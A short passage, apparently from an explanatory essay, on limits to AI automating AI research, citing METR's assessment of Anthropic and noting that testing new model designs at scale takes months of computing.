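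But people had posed the Riemann hypothesis long before, and Lean could check every step. Nobody has stated precisely what general AI is missing, and no program can check whether a proposed answer is right. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still use AI mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

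Testing a candidate design is also slow. If a design shows its advantage only at large scale, as the transformer did, an AI system that proposes a thousand designs in a day will still need months of computing to find out which ones work. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and it was assessing improvements to Anthropic's current kind of model, not the search for a new kind.
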